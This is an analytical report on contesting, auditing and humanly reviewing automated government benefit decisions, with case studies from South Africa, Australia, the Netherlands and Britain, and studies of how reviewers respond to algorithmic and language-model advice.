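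The court had still not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). The government has extended the grant until March 2028 and postponed a permanent replacement until the court rules.

### What a working appeal needs

The daughter should win because the money was never hers. The table lists what she would need to win and shows where people in other cases did not have it.

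| Part of the appeal | What it would do for the daughter | Where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell her about the refusal in time to object | Michigan, which sent notices to online accounts that people had stopped checking |
| Specific reasons | Show her that the R700 was the problem | The Netherlands, where even officials could not see what had raised a risk score |
| Access to the data and the rule | Let her compare the deposit with the definition of income | Idaho, which called its budget formula a trade secret |
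| New evidence | Let her show that the money was her mother's | South Africa |
| A reviewer who can depart from the result | Let someone who believes her approve the grant | Australian aged care, where the rules may bind reviewers to the algorithm's level |
| Payment during the review | Let her buy food while she waits | Telangana, which cancelled ration cards before families could object |
| A deadline for the reviewer | Get her an answer while it is still useful | The Netherlands, where the tax authority took far too long over objections |
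| Correction of similar cases | Help others whom the agency refused for the same reason | Robodebt, where the department cancelled debts only for those who won |

These parts depend on each other. If the tribunal only reruns the checks, the daughter's new right to send a letter is useless because nobody will read it. A full hearing before a judge can fail too, as it did for Dutch parents when the courts held for years that the tax authority had no power to be lenient.

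An agency has to give reasons specific enough for a person to answer. The daughter cannot tell which deposit the agency means when it writes only that it has found an "alternative income source". At the August hearing, the Global Center on AI Governance, an outside adviser to the court, argued that an automated decision about survival support requires "individualised, intelligible reasons". The agency could provide them easily, since its software already has the figures.

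Paying every claimant during the review is harder to justify. If an agency stops an existing benefit, it makes sense to keep paying until the appeal is over, because a wrong cut can do more harm than a few extra payments. But if every new applicant were paid while appealing, people with no claim could apply just to collect the money. A short deadline for the reviewer helps in both situations by reducing the agency's losses if it was right and the claimant's wait if it was wrong.

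### How many errors appeals miss

Even an appeals process with all these parts corrects only the errors that people appeal. Suppose an agency decides 1,000,000 applications and wrongly refuses 3 per cent of them, or 30,000. If 10 per cent of the people wrongly refused appeal, the tribunal gets 3,000 appeals from them. If 60 per cent of those succeed, it corrects 1,800 errors and 28,200 remain.

A success rate of 60 per cent is realistic. *Tribunal statistics quarterly, October to December 2025* reports that claimants won 58 per cent of the British social security and child support appeals that reached a hearing. That figure includes appeals that deserved to fail, so justified ones probably succeed somewhat more often.

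| Situation | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 10% appeal and 60% of them win | 1,800 | 28,200 |
| 10% appeal and all of them win | 3,000 | 27,000 |
| 50% appeal and 60% of them win | 9,000 | 21,000 |
| 10% appeal and 60% win, and the agency also fixes one fault that caused 10,000 of the errors | 11,200 | 18,800 |

A perfect tribunal would correct only 1,200 more errors than the ordinary one. The agency would correct far more by tracing one successful appeal to a faulty rule and reopening every case the rule had affected. In the last row, the agency corrects the 10,000 errors in those cases, and appeals correct 1,200 of the other 20,000.

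In the South African survey, men, people with poor internet access and people without higher education were less likely to challenge a refusal. Some respondents had given up because of what they heard from others. "The appeal doesn't change anything," one said. A tribunal that rarely helps anyone may therefore receive fewer justified appeals, and officials could mistake the low number for satisfaction. Appeals also miss nearly all the errors in claimants' favour, because hardly anyone appeals against being paid too much.

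If Brickhill's numbers are right, though, people in South Africa file 12 million appeals a year and win about 120,000, so a shortage of appeals isn't the main problem. Even if only one appeal in ten were justified, the tribunal would correct at most a tenth of the errors brought to it. Van Eeden is right that officials could not rehear a million cases a month by hand. But many of these cases must have the same few causes, and if the agency stopped counting every deposit as income, a lot of people would have no reason to appeal.

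### European rights to challenge and explanation

European Union law provides some of these protections directly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorises. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human step in.

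Automated benefit decisions usually fall under the GDPR's exception for decisions authorised by law. The GDPR requires the authorising law to contain suitable safeguards but does not list them, so a claimant's protection depends heavily on what her own parliament wrote.

Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and the EU Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023 made it harder for an organisation to escape it by having a person sign off on the software's output. A lender had turned down a German woman after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have faced a lender that could not explain the score and an agency that denied making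 the decision. The same reasoning could cover a government risk score if officials almost always refuse the people it flags. Whether it would cover the Dutch childcare model is less clear, because that model only selected applications for an official to check.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The GDPR entitles people refused this way to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court ruled that the customer must be able to understand which of her personal data were used and how, and that giving her a complex formula would not be enough. If the credit agency claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the customer's right to information against the agency's interest in secrecy. Idaho's claimants had to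 sue for years to obtain similar disclosure.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to certain high-risk systems, including those that authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits, and it can apply even if a person made the final decision. But it gives no right to a new decision. The Act's definition of AI also leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people, so Article 86 probably would not cover Robodebt's averaging or South Africa's bank check.

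Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems of this kind until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from the postponed rules but relies on their definition of high risk, so claimants probably cannot use it before then.

### Explaining a decision and showing that it was wrong

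In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the Court of Justice suggested that an organisation might meet its duty by telling people how different data would have changed the result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. The daughter's would be "you would have qualified if R76 less had come into your account". These explanations are easy to produce and understand, and the researchers who popularised them in 2017 hoped they would help people contest decisions. Two papers from 2026 argue that counterfactual explanations are poorly suited to this.

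Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish contesting a decision from recourse. Recourse means taking the decision as right and telling people what to change to succeed next time, while contesting a decision means showing that it was wrong. A counterfactual is mainly useful for recourse, and for the daughter the advice would be to receive less money.

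Their argument rests on three versions of the same decision. Take a bank that wants to lend to people who will repay:

- The *normatively correct* decision is to lend if the applicant would in fact repay.
- The *epistemically correct* decision is to lend if p(x) > τ, where x is the true information about her, p(x) is the true probability that someone with that information repays, and τ is the lowest probability the bank accepts.
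- The *actual* decision is to lend if p̂(x̃) > τ, where x̃ is the information on file and p̂ is the model's estimate.

Suppose a bank lends only when the estimated probability of repayment is at least 0.8. With accurate information, the model would estimate 0.85 for one applicant, but her file wrongly records an unpaid debt, so it estimates 0.6. The bank refuses her although she meets its standard.

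Suppose a bank tells a rejected loan applicant that she would have got the loan with €50 more income a month. This doesn't show that the bank was wrong to refuse her, even if she finds it absurd that such a small difference mattered. The bank may instead have been wrong to accept people with €50 more, or it may have been right in both cases, since any threshold has people just above and just below it. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that explanations of this kind can at most reveal an error somewhere near the applicant's case.

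They name three types of evidence that should make the bank reverse its decision by its own standards. The applicant can show that the information on file is false. She can point to a relevant fact that the model left out and that outweighs its prediction, as the mother's letter would in South Africa. Or she can show that other equally well-supported models would have accepted her. The last type is the least practical, because she cannot build rival models herself. It would also show only that the result depended on an arbitrary choice of model, not that she would repay.

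Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, agree that ordinary counterfactuals are a poor way to find errors in the data. But they think letting people run a limited number of their own test cases through the model would improve the method. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes a similar right, which people could use before going to court and without seeing the model's code. A refused applicant could test her record with an old job removed and see whether the answer changed. If it did, she would know the record was worth correcting. Cheats could use the same tests to find out what to lie about, though limiting the number of tests would make this harder.

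Test cases would not help the daughter much. She could enter a smaller deposit and see the refusal change to an approval, but she could not record that the money was her mother's, because the check has no place for that. She would need to see the legal definition of income and present her evidence to someone with the power to apply that definition.

### Does access to evidence win cases?

Stewart also tried to measure how much evidence matters. The study covers 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025, in 19 countries and in areas from housing to criminal justice. Stewart sorted the cases by how much the affected people learned about the system and whether they won.

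| Access to evidence | Won | Lost | Ongoing | Share of finished cases won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

All six claims that failed with full access were against online platforms, which Section 230, an American law, shields from liability for what their users post. Stewart concludes that people need both evidence and a law that recognises their claim. Stewart also warns that the figures do not show that access causes success, and there are several reasons to heed that warning in how the paper chose and classified its cases.

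The study's sample favours successful cases, because those it took from American regulators' published enforcement actions were settlements above $50,000 or formal findings, both of which it counts as successes. Regulators can also demand documents that ordinary claimants cannot get, so the study would tend to count these cases as ones with access. In one of them, a regulator used a company's hiring data to show that its software filtered out applicants over 55, and the company settled for $365,000.

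The study's classification of access is also a problem. In borderline cases, it recorded partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable allegations, and none if their allegations stayed general. But people with strong cases tend to make specific allegations, so the measure partly reflects the strength of the case. Some claimants may also have had no evidence because they lost early, since claimants in American courts usually get documents only after the judge has refused to dismiss the case.

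Only 11 cases without access had finished. If the 17 still ongoing all succeeded, the success rate would rise from 9 to 64 per cent. One person coded every case, then recoded 50 of them two weeks later and gave the same answer on access in 47. This shows that the coder was consistent, but not that someone else would have agreed.

The study also lists lack of access to evidence as the main obstacle in 126 of the 168 cases, although it records no access in only 28. So the claimants in at least 98 of the 126 had some access, and most people with access won. Those claimants may have lacked evidence at first and obtained it later, which would support the idea that getting it matters. But claimants can also win without relying on evidence about the software. The Arkansas claimants won because the state had not given proper public notice of its new method.

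A benefits agency could test the effect of access much better by sending the full record and the rule it applied to a random half of the people whose claims it refuses, then comparing how many in each half appeal and how many win.

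## Audits of automated decision systems

Auditors can find mistakes that nobody appeals against. They can compare the software with the law it is supposed to carry out, check a sample of its decisions against the evidence, or test whether its mistakes affect some people more than others. A system that passes one of these checks may still fail the others. In Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises unemployed people who miss appointments or don't look for work, the software followed its designers' specifications while unlawfully cancelling hundreds of people's benefits.

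### One word in the law

Australia introduced the framework in July 2018. People on unemployment benefits have to apply for jobs, see an employment adviser and carry out other tasks, and they get demerit points for missing them. Someone with five demerits enters a "penalty zone" if two reviews find her capable of doing the tasks. Her next failure costs her a week's payment, and the one after that costs two weeks'. A third ends her payments, and she has to reapply and go without money for four weeks.

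Until April 2022 the law required the government to cancel the payment if she had no reasonable excuse for the third failure. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, so an official who rejected her excuse also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response. It might not be if, for example, she had missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day.

Nobody changed the software, so when an official at Services Australia, which pays the benefits, recorded that a person had no reasonable excuse, the computer cancelled the payment immediately. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that officials never considered whether to cancel, and that the system gave them no opportunity to do so. This happened 985 times, to 964 people, between April 2022 and July 2024. The law entitled these people to have an official consider whether to cancel, though some might have lost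 their payments anyway.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which was responsible for the policy, had told Services Australia that the new wording would add flexibility without changing any process. Services Australia replied that it was "critically important" to meet and discuss the removal of "must". The agencies met four days later, DEWR repeated its assurance, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. Inside DEWR, the policy staff assumed the lawyers knew that the computer cancelled payments automatically, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff knew that the new wording was not designed to support this.

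When the two agencies checked the quality of their decisions, they concentrated on whether staff had followed the rules as the agencies understood them. Services Australia's checkers also looked for decisions that the law didn't support, but they too believed that automatic cancellation was lawful, so they could have read all 985 files without finding anything wrong.

Outside lawyers advising DEWR on another matter noticed in September 2023 that the cancellations might be unlawful. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July. The Ombudsman accepted that DEWR might not have had to act on the first warning, but thought DEWR knew enough to act by March. While DEWR waited, job seekers bore the risk that the cancellations were unlawful.

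### Tracing the code back to the statute

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consultancy Deloitte to examine whether the whole framework followed law and policy. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Final Report* (2025) describes documents that listed more than 370 rules in the software but did not consistently record which section of the law or policy each rule came from. The documents also mixed rules about whether a person had met their obligations with rules that only kept the software running. Staff had to work backwards from the code and data to explain how the system had handled a person's case. Deloitte found no records of officials exercising the discretion that the law required.

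If each rule had cited its section of the law, someone could have searched for the amended section in April 2022 and found the instruction to cancel for "no reasonable excuse". A lawyer would still have needed to read the new wording to see that it no longer supported the instruction. But this check needs no statistics or access to anyone's file, and it could have prevented all 985 cancellations.

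DEWR had separately reported three "IT defects" that affected 1,326 people. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) traced two of them to the original designers, who had translated the policy wrongly, rather than to the code, which correctly implemented their design. This made Deloitte more confident in the software's technical stability but less confident in its decisions. Programmers caused the third problem, which affected 73 people, while fixing an earlier one. Deloitte concluded that it could give no assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions.

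Deloitte's work has weaknesses. It was not an audit under Australia's auditing standards, and it did not include legal advice. The July 2025 version criticised missing legal references, but it contained wrong citations itself, as well as errors in its summary of the court case that ended Robodebt's income averaging. In October 2025 Deloitte (2025) apologised to DEWR and admitted that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records further corrections in February 2026. But the finding about the cancellations doesn't depend on Deloitte, because the Ombudsman reached the same conclusion from the agencies' own answers and emails.

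### What a sample of decisions can find

Auditors who know what the law requires can measure how often an agency gets decisions right. They draw cases at random, ask a reviewer to decide each one from the evidence without seeing the software's answer, and count how often the two answers differ. A reviewer who only reruns the software will find only technical faults.

Suppose auditors check 1,000 decisions and find that 30 of them, or 3 per cent, are wrong. The usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the error rate in the sample and n is the number of cases. Here that is about 1.1 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 2 and 4 per cent. The margin is almost the same whether the programme makes a hundred thousand decisions or ten million.

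Auditors have more difficulty estimating the error rate for a particular group from a random sample. If widowed pensioners make up 5 per cent of claims, a random sample of 1,000 claims will include only about 50 of theirs. At an error rate of 3 per cent, the margin of error for this group is almost 5 percentage points, which is larger than the rate itself. Even if the auditors found no errors among the 50, the group's true rate could be as high as 6 per cent.

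A low overall error rate can therefore hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose widowed pensioners make up 5 per cent of cases, and the software is wrong in 9 per cent of theirs and 2.7 per cent of everyone else's. The overall rate is 0.05 × 9 + 0.95 × 2.7, or about 3 per cent, and the random sample would contain only four or five errors in the pensioners' cases. Sampling the small group more heavily solves this problem.

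| Cases checked | Widowed pensioners in the sample | Errors expected among them | Margin for this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from all claims | 50 | 4 or 5 | About 8 points |
| 1,000 from widowed pensioners and 1,000 from everyone else | 1,000 | 90 | About 2 points |

The auditors then have to weight the results, because widowed pensioners make up half of the larger sample but only a twentieth of the claims. Without weighting, they would report a misleading overall error rate of almost 6 per cent.

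Auditors also need to sample rare outcomes separately. In late 2024, about 641,000 people a month had obligations under the Targeted Compliance Framework. A random sample of 1,000 of them would have included one or two of the 964 people with unlawful cancellations, if any. Every decision in a sample of third-failure cancellations would have been unlawful, though a reviewer would have had to know the new law to recognize this.

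When an agency uses a risk score, auditors also have to check claims that the software did not flag. Checking only the flagged claims shows how many people the software wrongly flagged, but not how many errors it missed.

### Who bears the errors

In December 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* reported that First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those affected by unlawful cancellations, but 16 per cent of those using the main employment service. About a quarter of the people affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy.

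The software cancelled the payment of everyone who reached a third failure without an accepted excuse, so the disparity probably arose earlier, when employment advisers gave out demerits and officials judged excuses. The advisers work for outside companies, and the Ombudsman found that officials overturned many of their decisions. An auditor who tested only the cancellation code would have found that it treated everyone alike.

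Amsterdam tried to prevent unfair errors in Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications and picked out those that staff should investigate. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes the project. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect and limited it to 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims. It left out nationality, gender and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity.

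The city also consulted outside experts and its Participation Council, a group of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council objected to the project. Some members thought the city should not score applicants for suspicion at all, even by a fairer method, so no test of the model's accuracy could have resolved their objection.

Leaving out nationality did not prevent bias. When the city tested an early version, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. The developers then reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted for more than others. In a hypothetical data set, 180 of 300 non-Dutch applicants and 280 of 700 Dutch applicants had errors. The error rates are 60 and 40 per cent, and the overall rate is 46 per cent. If each non-Dutch applicant with an error counts as 0.77 of a case and each one without an error as 1.35, the non-Dutch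 rate falls to 46 per cent. Weights of 1.15 and 0.9 raise the Dutch rate to the same level. A model trained on the reweighted data is less likely to treat characteristics common among non-Dutch applicants as signs of error.

This reduced the model's bias in the city's tests. But when the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, it was biased in a different way, and was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women. The model was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, and the city abandoned it.

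Reweighting adjusts a model to past applicants, and new ones may differ from them. A short pilot also produces few wrongful flags in any one group, so some of the reversal may have been chance. But the city had promised a fairer and more effective model, and it could not show that the model was either. It deserves credit for running a test the model could fail and accepting the result. The caseworkers who went back to choosing cases may be biased too, and an auditor could test their choices the same way.

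### Choosing a measure of fairness

Amsterdam judged fairness mainly by looking at the people its model wrongly flagged. It could have chosen other measures, and a model that is fair by one measure is often unfair by another. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a benefit. Group A's applications contain errors twice as often as group B's, perhaps because more people in group A have irregular jobs and find the form harder to fill in.

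| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with errors | 200 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Share of all applicants flagged | 24% | 17% |
| Share of error-free applicants flagged | 10% | 10% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 33% | 53% |

Group A faces more investigations overall, and a flag against someone in group B is more likely to be wrong than right, even though the model's error rates seem fair. In both groups, the model catches 80 per cent of errors and flags 10 per cent of applicants who made no mistake.

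Better programming cannot remove this conflict. Let p be the share of a group's applications with errors, c the share of those errors that the model catches, f the share of flags that are wrong, and w the share of error-free applicants whom it flags. Then

w = p/(1 − p) × f/(1 − f) × c.

Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* that if the groups have different values of p but the same c and f, they must have different values of w. The only exceptions are when the system makes no wrongful flags or catches no errors.

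Somebody therefore has to decide what to equalise. A city will choose w if it wants every honest applicant to face the same risk of investigation, or f if it wants investigators to take a flag equally seriously whoever it concerns. If it thinks that past investigations exaggerated group A's errors, it may prefer to investigate the same share of each group. These are disagreements about who should put up with unnecessary investigations so that the city can recover money. A data scientist can work out the effects of each choice, but elected councillors should make the decision in public.

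### Britain's Universal Credit models

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to choose which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, to check for fraud. The Guardian's *Revealed: bias found in AI system used to detect UK benefits fraud* (Booth, 2024) described an internal assessment obtained by the Public Law Project, a legal charity. The assessment found that the system's mistaken selections varied by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had not yet tested for bias by race, sex or religion. It had also blacked out details of which groups fared worse, so outsiders could not tell whom the system was biased against.

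The department said a person always made the final decision on a claim. That may prevent a wrongful refusal, but the claimant may still wait longer for her money while staff investigate. Measuring that delay for each group would be a more useful reply to the finding.

The public learned in November 2026 that the department was running a live test of a model for choosing which Universal Credit claims to review. Such a test can be very informative if staff also review a random set of claims without knowing which ones the model chose. The department could then compare how many errors each method finds, how many the model misses and how these figures vary between groups. If staff reviewed only the model's choices, they would find errors mainly among the kinds of claims it selects. Retraining the model on those results could then make a bias look like a real difference between claimants.

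### Who can order an audit and stop the system

The Ombudsman can investigate on his own initiative, but he first has to know about a problem. DEWR made no announcement when it paused the unlawful cancellations in July 2024. It briefed the Ombudsman's office in late November and mentioned the problem publicly a day later in a statistics release. An outside auditor should be able to pick a system without waiting for a disclosure or a complaint, and should have a right to its code, rules and case records.

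A department should also commission audits, because its own staff know where to look. But whoever commissions an audit decides its scope. The figure of 964 people covers only one type of cancellation. Economic Justice Australia, a network of legal centres, estimates that about 310,000 people lost payments illegally. Most of them apparently lost payments under a different rule, which applied to people who had not got back in touch with their employment service within four weeks. The group campaigns against the penalties, and the Ombudsman's two reports do not test its estimate. Even if the estimate is several times too high, the reports dealt with a small part of the problem.

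The auditor should also be able to publish without the department's permission. Publication can still help after an agency has admitted its mistake. By 1 December 2025, DEWR had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964 people, on average about $1,440 each. In a second report, the Ombudsman called the process unfair because people claiming for further losses had to find old records to prove them, even though the agencies had made the error.

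Stopping the system is harder, since the Ombudsman could only recommend that DEWR keep cancellations off until it had fixed them. DEWR's August 2026 *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* leaves the decision to restart with the department's secretary, once she is satisfied that the system will operate lawfully. On 26 October DEWR resumed cancellations under the four-week rule and suspensions for refusing work. It expects to resume the remaining penalties in early 2027.

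Parliament had also ordered the secretary in 2022 to issue a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on matters such as bias, privacy and transparency, but it was still a draft when the penalties resumed. In a joint protest, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026), the Antipoverty Centre and four other organisations that advise DEWR on the penalties said the department had not answered their questions about whether the system was lawful. The Antipoverty Centre also issued its own guide to help claimants protect themselves, according to The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026).

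An order to stop an automated process also has to take effect. In September 2024 DEWR paused cancellations under the four-week rule, but another 45 people lost their payments anyway. DEWR blamed errors in its internal processes and introduced daily manual checks. It should have tested beforehand whether it could turn the cancellations off.

There are good reasons not to let an auditor shut down a welfare system. Nobody elected the auditor, and stopping the payments could hurt far more people than the fault. A narrower power would avoid most of this danger. The auditor could suspend penalties, cancellations and debt collection for a fixed period, such as 90 days, while payments continued. A court or parliament could end the suspension early or extend it. The government would pay some people who should have lost their benefits, but that would do much less harm than cutting off people who should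 have kept them.

### Registers and automatic legal checks

Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. Amsterdam opened one in 2020, and the Dutch government opened a national register in 2022. In Britain, central government departments have had to publish records of their algorithmic tools since 2024. The Guardian reported in November 2024 that no department had published a record after the requirement began, but departments have published dozens since then.

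Journalists and auditors can use a register to learn that a system exists and which office to ask about it. This is useful because people in Arkansas lost hours of home care without knowing that an algorithm was responsible. But the agency usually writes its own entry, and a general description of the software's purpose would not have exposed Australia's unlawful cancellations. To expose them, the entry would have needed to list each rule, the section of law behind it, and the date a lawyer last compared the two. A register limited to artificial intelligence would probably leave out the framework's software, as would the EU's AI Act.

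Software may be able to do some of the work of comparing decisions with regulations. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, tested a method on CalFresh, California's food aid programme. They used a language model to translate the programme's regulations into logical statements, each with a reference to its source. The model also translated an agency's explanation to a claimant. A program called a solver then checked whether the regulations, the explanation, the facts and the decision could all be true. If they could not, it listed the conflicting provisions.

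In one case, a county had stopped benefits for a woman living alone because her monthly income from earnings and unemployment insurance was $2,678.41, above the limit of $2,082. The solver found the explanation consistent with the regulations. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" but kept the explanation, the solver returned a contradiction that cited the gross income rule.

They did the same with 50 cases from California's appeal hearings, which gave them 50 genuine decisions and 50 reversed ones. The solver classified about 98 per cent correctly. It was less accurate at identifying the right provisions. Its scores ranged from 0.51 for income cases to 0.83 for citizenship cases, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and irrelevant provisions.

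This was an easy test because any clerk would spot the contradiction between a decision that someone qualifies and an explanation that she earns too much. Real notices go wrong in less obvious ways, such as using an outdated income figure or leaving out an exception. The method also checks the explanation, not the decision, as Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla make clear, so a notice can pass even when the claimant was entitled to the money. And if the language model mistranslates a regulation, the solver will apply the mistranslation exactly, as the Australian software did.

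The method might not have caught the Australian cancellations either. A notice that the agency had cancelled a payment because the person had no reasonable excuse is logically consistent with a law under which the agency "may" do so. The solver would have found a problem only if someone had added a condition that an official must first consider whether to cancel, and had required evidence that the official did. Anyone who understood the amendment well enough to write that condition could have told DEWR to change the software.

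## Human review and override

A person who checks a decision before it takes effect can stop a mistake that an appeal or audit might find only months later. Governments often promise this check when they automate. But the reviewing official may have no real choice. Michigan staff, for example, had to treat a claimant's silence as fraud. TechDispatch (2025), a European data protection bulletin, lists two common mistaken assumptions: that the people overseeing a system have the authority to decide, and that they have a working way to override it.

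### Four powers to intervene

Suppose software denies a disabled woman help with her rent because her file shows savings of €12,000 and the limit is €10,000. The power an official needs to help her depends on what has gone wrong.

| What is wrong | Power needed | Where officials have had it |
|---|---|---|
| She has only €2,000, and the file is wrong | Correct the input | Australian aged care, where delegates can send an assessment back |
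| She has €12,000 but needs it for a new wheelchair | Replace the result | Idaho, where managers could raise a care budget for "health and safety" |
| A software update counts everyone's savings twice | Suspend the system | Australia's employment department, which paused benefit cancellations |
| The limit is too low for disabled people in general | Change the rule | Australian ministers, who promised new priority rules for motor neurone disease |

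Suppose software refuses a woman support because her savings for a wheelchair exceed a limit. An official who can only correct inputs, like Australia's aged care assessors, can't help her if the savings are real, unless the official falsifies the file. An official who can replace the result can help her, but the next person saving for a wheelchair will get the same refusal. Suspending the system protects everyone the fault affects, but it also delays correct decisions. Only changing the rule permanently fixes a bad limit, and front-line officials hardly ever have that power.

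Officials may also have a formal power to override software that is hard to use in practice, as in Telangana, where they had to justify departing from the software but not accepting it. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), reviewers need a clear role, the relevant information when they decide, practice on cases known to be wrong, and assurance that overriding won't harm their careers. An agency could check whether overriding harms careers by comparing the promotions of staff who often override with those of staff who rarely do.

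### Screeners who noticed wrong scores

When someone calls the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a screener decides whether to send an investigator to the family. In August 2016 the county began showing screeners a risk score from 1 to 20. If the software scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or higher, the screener needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. Then a technical fault corrupted some of the data behind the scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores screeners saw with the ones they should have seen.

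Screeners investigated 66 per cent of all the cases that the software marked for mandatory investigation and 57 per cent of those it marked by mistake, so they resisted some false alarms but acted on most. They did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the others. After investigating, social workers opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15 per cent of the second, which suggests that the screeners had noticed real danger.

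The screeners had heard the call themselves, and they had the access and time to look up the family in the county's records, which still had the correct information. They had also learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions probably helped, but they studied the fault after it had happened and couldn't vary each condition separately. Screeners who have always worked with a score may be worse at noticing that it is wrong.

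### People who followed bad advice

Other research is less encouraging. In Dutch experiments, people judged teachers using a prediction of their performance that contradicted other evidence. They didn't follow an algorithm's prediction more readily than a human expert's, so the experiments found no automation bias. But they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Civil servants in a later experiment didn't show this pattern, perhaps because the childcare benefits scandal had just made them more alert to discrimination.

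Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, researchers at the European Commission, asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from a fair or a biased AI. Participants followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases whether or not the AI was biased. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. Someone who sees one application at a time can't easily tell that the software favours men, but an auditor who compares thousands can.

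Language models make the reviewer's job harder because they give fluent reasons for wrong answers as well as right ones. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for food aid. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the aid programme's rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers chose the suggestions in advance so that 53 to 100 per cent of those each caseworker saw were correct.

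Advice from the best chatbots raised caseworkers' accuracy from 49 per cent to 76 per cent. The table covers the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion.

| Questions | Right with no suggestion | Right with a correct suggestion | Right with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, which most caseworkers could have answered without help. The caseworkers also rejected many correct suggestions. The best chatbots were right at least 96 per cent of the time, 20 percentage points more often than the people using them. If these caseworkers had reviewed decisions by software that accurate, they would have added more errors than they removed. Their opinion of the chatbot's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with its real accuracy (0.04).

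The caseworkers lacked most of what the Allegheny screeners had. The researchers asked them not to use other tools, and the caseworkers typically spent less than 40 seconds on a question. They were also less specialised than the government staff who decide food aid claims. The experiment shows how people perform when they have little to check a suggestion against, and many agencies organise review this way.

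Adding citations to a model's advice may not help human reviewers catch its errors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 71 to 83 per cent with a language model's help. When they had been wrong on their own, they adopted correct advice 77 per cent of the time if it carried a citation and 34 per cent if it didn't. But when they had been right, they resisted wrong advice only 35 per cent of the time if it carried a citation, compared with 92 per cent if it didn't. The advice with citations may have differed in other ways, but the physicians seem to have treated a citation as a reason to believe the advice rather than something to check.

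Citations worked better in a legal experiment. When a debtor doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and the court has to check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues gave 66 law students such cases to review. The students were 6.0 per cent more accurate and 25.9 per cent faster on the average legal requirement with help from a language model that highlighted the relevant passages in the case file. They could verify each recommendation by reading the highlighted passage. They also had more time than court staff get.

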